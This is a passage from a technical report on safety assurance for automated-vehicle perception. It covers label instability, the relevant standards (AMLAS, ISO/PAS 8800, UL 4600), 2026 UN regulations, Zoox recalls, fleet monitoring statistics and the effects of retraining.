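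SMIRK follows the opposite rule for unfamiliar inputs. If its novelty detector flags an image as different from the training data, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake. The developers chose this rule because they considered needless braking very hard for a driver to counteract, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses. That reasoning depends on an attentive driver. In a driverless vehicle, the same rule would remove protection from a pedestrian who looks unlike those in the training data.

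### Where published methods cover temporal instability

AMLAS guides developers through six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces part of the argument. AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the whole system and assumes they are correct. ISCaP can complement it by connecting a vehicle-level crash target to a requirement on perception.

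Hawkins and colleagues note that some misclassifications are more dangerous than others. Reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than reading it as 30 mph. But their example performance requirements, such as recognising whether a person is present with at least 93% accuracy, apply to single frames. When developers set the safety requirements, they therefore have to add a limit on how long a label may stay wrong. They also have to test that limit with the tracker and planner connected, because the model alone does not determine how the vehicle uses a sequence of labels.

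SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS and added a requirement for performance across successive images. For pedestrians within 80 metres, 99% of sequences of five successive images must contain no more than one miss. This is stricter than their requirement of 93% accuracy on single images. If misses were independent and occurred in 7% of images, about 4% of sequences would contain two or more, four times the 1% allowed.

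The requirement still allows a system to miss one pedestrian in 100 throughout the approach, because the failing 1% of sequences could all come from the same few pedestrians. A requirement that counts whole approaches would catch this. It would also need to cover labels explicitly if the system had more than one class.

Abrecht and colleagues list 14 safety concerns about deep learning in perception, grouped under the open world, the data, the network, and its evaluation. They treat temporal instability as part of brittleness, one of the network concerns, rather than as a separate concern. Their example is an object that the system detects only sporadically or with strongly varying confidence. They warn that this makes tracking harder and suggest that combining sensors may help. Instability also comes up under the concern about evaluation that ignores safety, where they cite a test of successive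 predictions for pedestrians who interact with the vehicle.

A developer who uses the catalogue as a checklist could address brittleness with image-noise tests alone and never examine a sequence of labels. It is safer to give label instability its own line in the safety case and link it to both concerns.

### Doubts an assessor should raise

An assessor should first ask whether several sensors can fail for the same reason. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million times. But if 1% of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as fog, the joint rate is about one in 90,000, eleven times as high. The developer cannot rule this out from each sensor's separate error rate, and should count joint failures on the same crossings and examine everything the two systems have in common, including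 training data, annotators and timing.

The test data may also not represent the roads where the fleet will drive. Czarnecki and Salay recommend annotating features such as lighting and occlusion so that developers can calculate how well the data cover the intended conditions. The assessor can compare the share of data from each condition with fleet records and ask for test crossings from places absent from the training data. AMLAS gives the medical example of a model for detecting acute kidney failure that learned from data in which 93.6% of the patients were male, so its reported accuracy was weak evidence of how well it worked for women.

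Confidence estimates may also become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. A developer can test for this by leaving one condition, such as snow, out of the calibration data and checking whether confidence still matches accuracy in snow. If it does not, the safety argument cannot rely on confidence there. Either the planner must allow for every class that could plausibly be present, or the vehicle must not operate in that condition. Czarnecki and Salay propose using the frequency of novel inputs during operation to measure how much the roads differ from the training data.

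Software changes can invalidate evidence even when the perception network stays the same. In the ISCaP case study, the pattern of 14 missed frames depends on a tracker that loses a car after nine missed frames. If an update made the tracker lose the car after five, a pattern of ten would be enough, and the limit for ordinary scenes would rise from about 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 300. The developer should therefore list which claims depend on each part of the software and repeat the affected calculations and tests after every change. Running old recordings through the new software saves much of the work, but developers who keep reusing the same recordings may tune the system to them, so some test data should be withheld from the developers.

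The annotations limit all of these answers. Hawkins and colleagues report that the same model for reading retinal images appeared to make 30% fewer errors when specialists settled disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote. If annotators disagree about what an object is in one crossing out of 1,000, no test against their annotations can support a claim of one wrong label in 10,000. The developer has to measure that disagreement and resolve the disputed crossings before counting failures.

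## Meeting standards, gaining approval and monitoring after release

A vehicle needs more than a finished safety case before it can go on the road, and who must accept the case depends on the country. In Europe, an authority examines and certifies a new vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the federal standards, and the regulator acts if a defect appears later. Conformity to an ISO or UL standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Conformity does not give a manufacturer the right to sell a vehicle, but an authority may accept it as evidence.

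### What the standards ask about labels

A memory fault that corrupts an object's class number falls under ISO 26262. Most class flicker falls under ISO 21448, because a network that gives two classes nearly equal scores has no broken part. The ISO 21448 term for such a limitation is "functional insufficiency".

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to learned components. None of its clause titles mentions labels that change over time, so developers must handle them under more general duties. A limit on how long a label may stay wrong fits naturally under clause 9.5.4, on restricting insufficient outputs. The longest run of wrong labels and the time to a stable label belong under clause 9.5.5, which covers metrics and thresholds. For unknown objects, ISO's August 2024 draft has annex sections on out-of-distribution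 data (G.3.2) and on calibration and uncertainty (G.4.4). That annex is informative, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

| Standard | Subject | Where an unstable or unknown label belongs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | malfunctions of electronics and software | label errors caused by faulty hardware or a coding mistake |
| ISO 21448 | limitations of a system that works as designed | flicker, steadily wrong labels, objects outside the class set |
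| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | learned components in road vehicles | limits and measures (9.5.4, 9.5.5), fleet data (14.7) |
| ISO/TS 5083 | automated driving systems as a whole | hazards at vehicle level; Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 |
| UL 4600 | safety cases for autonomous products | the argument that the remaining perception errors are acceptable |

None of the five sets a permitted rate of label changes. ISO explains that it can't write detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because AI applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers therefore have to make an assurance argument specific to each project. The document also leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards, so before applying it, developers have to find out what happens when the system labels a pedestrian "vehicle". ISO already lists the document for revision.

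### A road-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, applies the specification to a camera-based stop sign detector. The example covers the process from safety requirements to verification and ends before the vehicle goes into operation.

The work starts with an analysis of how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. Dividing that number by the number of signs expected over the same distance gives the permitted probability of missing one sign. Because the camera records each sign in many frames, the system's architect must also specify how many detections the vehicle needs for a safe response. The resulting requirement is that the detector correctly finds stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. A second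 requirement appears to allow false detections in at most 1% of frames without a sign. At 10 frames per second, that is up to one false detection every ten seconds on average, so later software has to remove most of them. The third requires the detector to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Label stability should be addressed at this first stage. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 80 metres in four seconds, or 40 frames at 10 Hz. The wording allows the 95% to apply either to each approach or to the average over all frames. Under the first reading, the detector may fail in at most two of those 40 frames. Under the second, it could miss one sign in 20 for the entire approach and still pass. With 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles (an invented figure), that would permit five completely missed signs over that distance.

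It also matters where the errors occur. With the 0.3-second delay and gentle braking used earlier, the car needs about 73 metres to stop. That leaves seven metres, or three whole frames, for the label to settle. A requirement based on the time budget would be that the label is correct after that, on every approach.

Hawkins then translates the three requirements into a single requirement that the network achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The developer has to justify that this threshold satisfies the original requirements. The developer cannot do this for label stability, because average precision does not measure it, so the network needs a separate requirement, such as a limit on the longest run of wrong labels.

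The example uses about 52,000 images of German road signs in 43 classes, and the data must represent every viable combination of the conditions. The levels listed for these conditions give 1,728 combinations, so one image of each class in each combination would take more than 74,000 images. Some combinations are not viable, but many of the others will have few or no real images. Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic rain, fog and glare.

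To test label stability, the developer also needs successive frames of the same sign, and any synthetic weather has to change plausibly between them. If the software generates new raindrops independently for each frame, the errors will probably be more scattered than on a real road, and a majority vote over a few frames will look better than it is. The example sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. With video, the developer should instead set aside whole approaches to a sign, so that near-identical frames do not end up in both the training and test sets.

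In the example, rare warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife are merged into one class because there are too few images of each. The results then no longer show any flicker between these signs. This is harmless only if the signs all belong to the same response group, which cannot be inferred from the number of available images.

For verification, people who did not develop the network assemble a separate dataset with difficult combinations, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light. The chosen network keeps its mean average precision at 0.90 up to a simulated haze level of 0.5. Sequences in which the haze thickens during an approach would also be useful. The developer also has to test the object database that receives the detections. It merges and discards objects because its capacity is limited, so it could lose a label that the detector got right.

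### The law at the end of 2026

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in two votes on 24 June 2026. According to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, one set falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. The other falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada and does not provide for mutual recognition.

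The regulation under the 1958 agreement cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of them (at least 13 of the 62) object. In *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month, which does not fit this timetable.

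According to WAM, manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test environments and evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The vehicle must record safety-relevant data and drive at least as well as a competent human driver. After release, the manufacturer must monitor and report on performance. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the version under the 1998 agreement as based on a safety case, with no single performance figure to meet.

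The duty to avoid unreasonable risk therefore covers unstable labels, and the manufacturer has to propose and defend its own limit. The comparison with a human driver helps with unknown objects. A competent driver who can't identify something in the road slows down, so a manufacturer would struggle to defend a vehicle that keeps its speed because it can't classify an obstacle.

Two authorities could still judge the same evidence differently. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on what evidence manufacturers should provide, which is meant to make authorities apply the rules in the same way. The responsible UN working party expected a revised draft at its September 2026 session.

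The EU incorporates UN regulations into its own type approval through Regulation 2018/858. They become either requirements or alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025). Until Regulation No. 185 takes effect, manufacturers have to rely on the EU's own rules for fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426.

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has begun to develop one. The agency is also drafting its first major guidance for developers since 2017, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA aims to finish the standards within the current presidential term.

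NHTSA has also granted Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, an exemption to carry paying passengers in a vehicle without mirrors or manual controls. The exemption releases Zoox from certain equipment standards but does not certify the vehicle's perception. Federal oversight of perception depends mainly on finding defects after release.

### How a perception gap becomes a defect

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, which nobody had closed off with cones. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas.

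In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox reports that it told the regulator about the event on 25 June and decided on 7 July to recall the software in 105 vehicles. It described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. Zoox introduced temporary measures to keep its vehicles away from active fires, and released corrected software on 15 July.

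In its recall report, Zoox left the fields for a violated federal standard blank, so the recall rests on the risk itself. The company found only one such event and no injuries. A perception gap can therefore count as a defect even without a statistically convincing number of failures.

The field for the cause is blank too, so the public report does not show whether the software failed to detect the smoke, gave it a harmless label, or detected it correctly but planned badly. Each of these failures needs a different repair. Smoke is also hard for the class-independent monitors described earlier to handle, because a developer who filters out exhaust fumes to prevent needless braking may also filter out smoke from a fire.

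The day after Zoox decided on the recall, the head of NHTSA wrote to all developers of driverless systems (NHTSA, 2026). The agency had found a pattern of vehicles driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. It called the inability to detect and respond to such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected describing them as rare "edge cases". NHTSA did not order a recall in the letter, but it warned of enforcement.

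ISO 21448 also uses the term "functional insufficiency", and the choice of term matters because software can be functionally insufficient while working exactly as designed. The letter also makes it hard for developers to keep counting emergency scenes as unidentified patterns in their risk calculations. Emergency scenes need their own scenarios, requirements and tests.

An earlier recall is closer to the problem of unstable tracks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how a Zoox vehicle that is stopped or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. The rule of keeping an object's earlier positions applies here too. A person who was lying beside the vehicle a moment ago is probably still there, so a missing detection is not evidence that the way is clear.

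The regulator also acts on needless braking. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox vehicles that braked unexpectedly and were hit from behind. It closed the investigation when Zoox issued a recall. A developer therefore cannot satisfy the regulator by making its vehicles brake hard whenever a label is doubtful.

Correct labels may not be enough for safety, because a system can label every traffic cone correctly and still fail to recognise that a row of them closes the lane. Transport Topics (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed.

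### Which label events to log

The new UN rules require a data recorder, but its contents may not be enough for studying labels. In February 2026, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed changes to the provisions on "detected objects", as GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) records. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists further amendments to the recording requirements before the final version. Whatever the recorder stores, the developer also needs data from ordinary driving to find out how often labels fail. Clause 14.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the collection of such data. A suitable log would include these events:

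| Event | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Label still unsettled when the time budget runs out | the misperception pattern in the safety case |
| Change of response group after the deadline | labels that settle and then fail |
| Track ends and another with a different label starts in the same place | label changes hidden by the tracker |
| Lidar obstacle with no entry in the object list | missed objects |
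| "Unknown" object near the vehicle's path, with the reason for the label | novel objects and gaps in the class set |
| Movement that does not fit the label | some steadily wrong labels |
| Hard braking or help from a remote worker | needless braking and errors that no monitor caught |

Each record should contain the class scores, positions, software version and several seconds of raw sensor data. Reviewers need the sensor data to check whether the software's output was right.

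The vehicle has no ground truth on the road, but later frames can partly replace it. A label at 10 metres is usually more reliable than one at 100 metres, so software can compare the two after the vehicle has passed and calculate how long the early label was wrong. This comparison misses any object that the system mislabels throughout the approach, so people also have to review a random sample of uneventful driving.

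### When the log should raise an alert

At the rates in the safety-case example, the invented fleet of 1,000 vehicles meets 3,650 pedestrians a year who cross away from a crosswalk. It should record 0.365 cases a year in which the label stays unsettled too long. If cases occur independently, the chance of two or more in a year is

$$1-e^{-0.365}(1+0.365)\approx5\%.$$

Two cases in a year would therefore be a good reason to doubt the claim. But if the true rate were ten times as high as claimed, the second case would occur after six and a half months on average. Half of these cases end in a crash, so by then the fleet would have had one crash on average.

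Monitoring a more frequent event gives an earlier warning. Suppose labels use up more than half of the time budget in one crossing in 100. The fleet meets about 300 crossings in 30 days, so it should record about three such crossings. An alert set to go off at eight or more would give a false alarm in about 1.2% of months, or once in seven years. If the rate tripled, the alert would have a 68% chance of going off each month.

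Separate counts for darkness, rain or a new city can reveal a problem that is not visible in the total, but they also produce more false alerts. With 20 independent counts at the same false-alert rate, at least one would produce a false alert in about 21% of months. The developer can require a quick review after any alert and restrict the fleet only after confirming a hazard. Any case in which an unsettled label nearly caused a crash needs investigation, whatever the count is.

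### Adding a new object type

If reviewers keep finding electric scooter riders labelled "pedestrian", the developer first has to decide whether the vehicle should respond to them differently from pedestrians. Their speed makes the pedestrian response group a poor fit. The developer can add them to the cyclist group if it suits them. Otherwise they need their own group, which raises the number of response groups from six to seven and adds 12 possible confusions to trace.

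Annotators then need a written definition of the new class and have to correct the old data. If thousands of scooter riders are still labelled as pedestrians in the training set, the network will learn both labels for the same object, and the new class may itself cause flicker.

The rest of the software also has to handle the new class. If its settings depend on class, as Autoware's do, one setting that lacks the new class could stop the software from tracking a correctly labelled scooter rider, predicting their path or planning a stop for them. The developer should test the whole software chain before release and, until then, limit the vehicle's speed or keep it away from places with many scooters.

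After adding the scooter class, developers also need another object type to test how the network treats novel objects, because it has now trained on scooters.

### What a retrained model invalidates

Retraining changes the network's errors even if the class set stays the same. ISO/PAS 8800 groups retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment in clause 14.8.3. Much of the safety case can survive, but the developer has to check each kind of evidence:

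| Earlier evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| How often the fleet meets each scenario | still valid on the same roads |
| Response groups | still valid if the classes, planner and road rules are unchanged |
| Time budget | check again, because the distance of first detection may change |
| Rate of unsettled labels | measure again on whole crossings |
| Calibration, prediction-set thresholds and uncertainty wrappers | fit and test again |
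| Novelty thresholds based on values inside the network | set and test again |
| Chance of a crash once a label is unsettled | still valid only if error lengths, tracker and planner are unchanged |
| Tests of a separate lidar monitor | still valid if it shares no retrained part |
| Fleet hours without a failure | evidence about the old model only |

A developer can measure the new model's labels by replaying recorded crossings. The replay also shows how the vehicle would have behaved, but only until the new software would have chosen a different speed or path. After that, the recorded images no longer match where the vehicle would be, so the developer needs simulation or a new drive.

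The old and new models should run on the same crossings, and the report should list every crossing that the old model passed and the new one fails. If the old model failed on three crossings and the new one fails on two others, the total number of failures has fallen, but two kinds of crossing may have become more dangerous.

Frequent updates also weaken the statistical argument. A test with 95% confidence passes an inadequate model up to 5% of the time. If a developer tries 20 barely inadequate models, each on a fresh sample, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The final candidate therefore needs a test on crossings that the developer did not use to choose it.

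Under type approval, a manufacturer must notify the authority of changes to an approved vehicle type, and the authority decides whether to require new tests. In the United States, Zoox could release its corrected software eight days after deciding on the recall, without prior approval. The quick release shortened the time vehicles drove with a known defect, but the recall report contains no test results for the new version.
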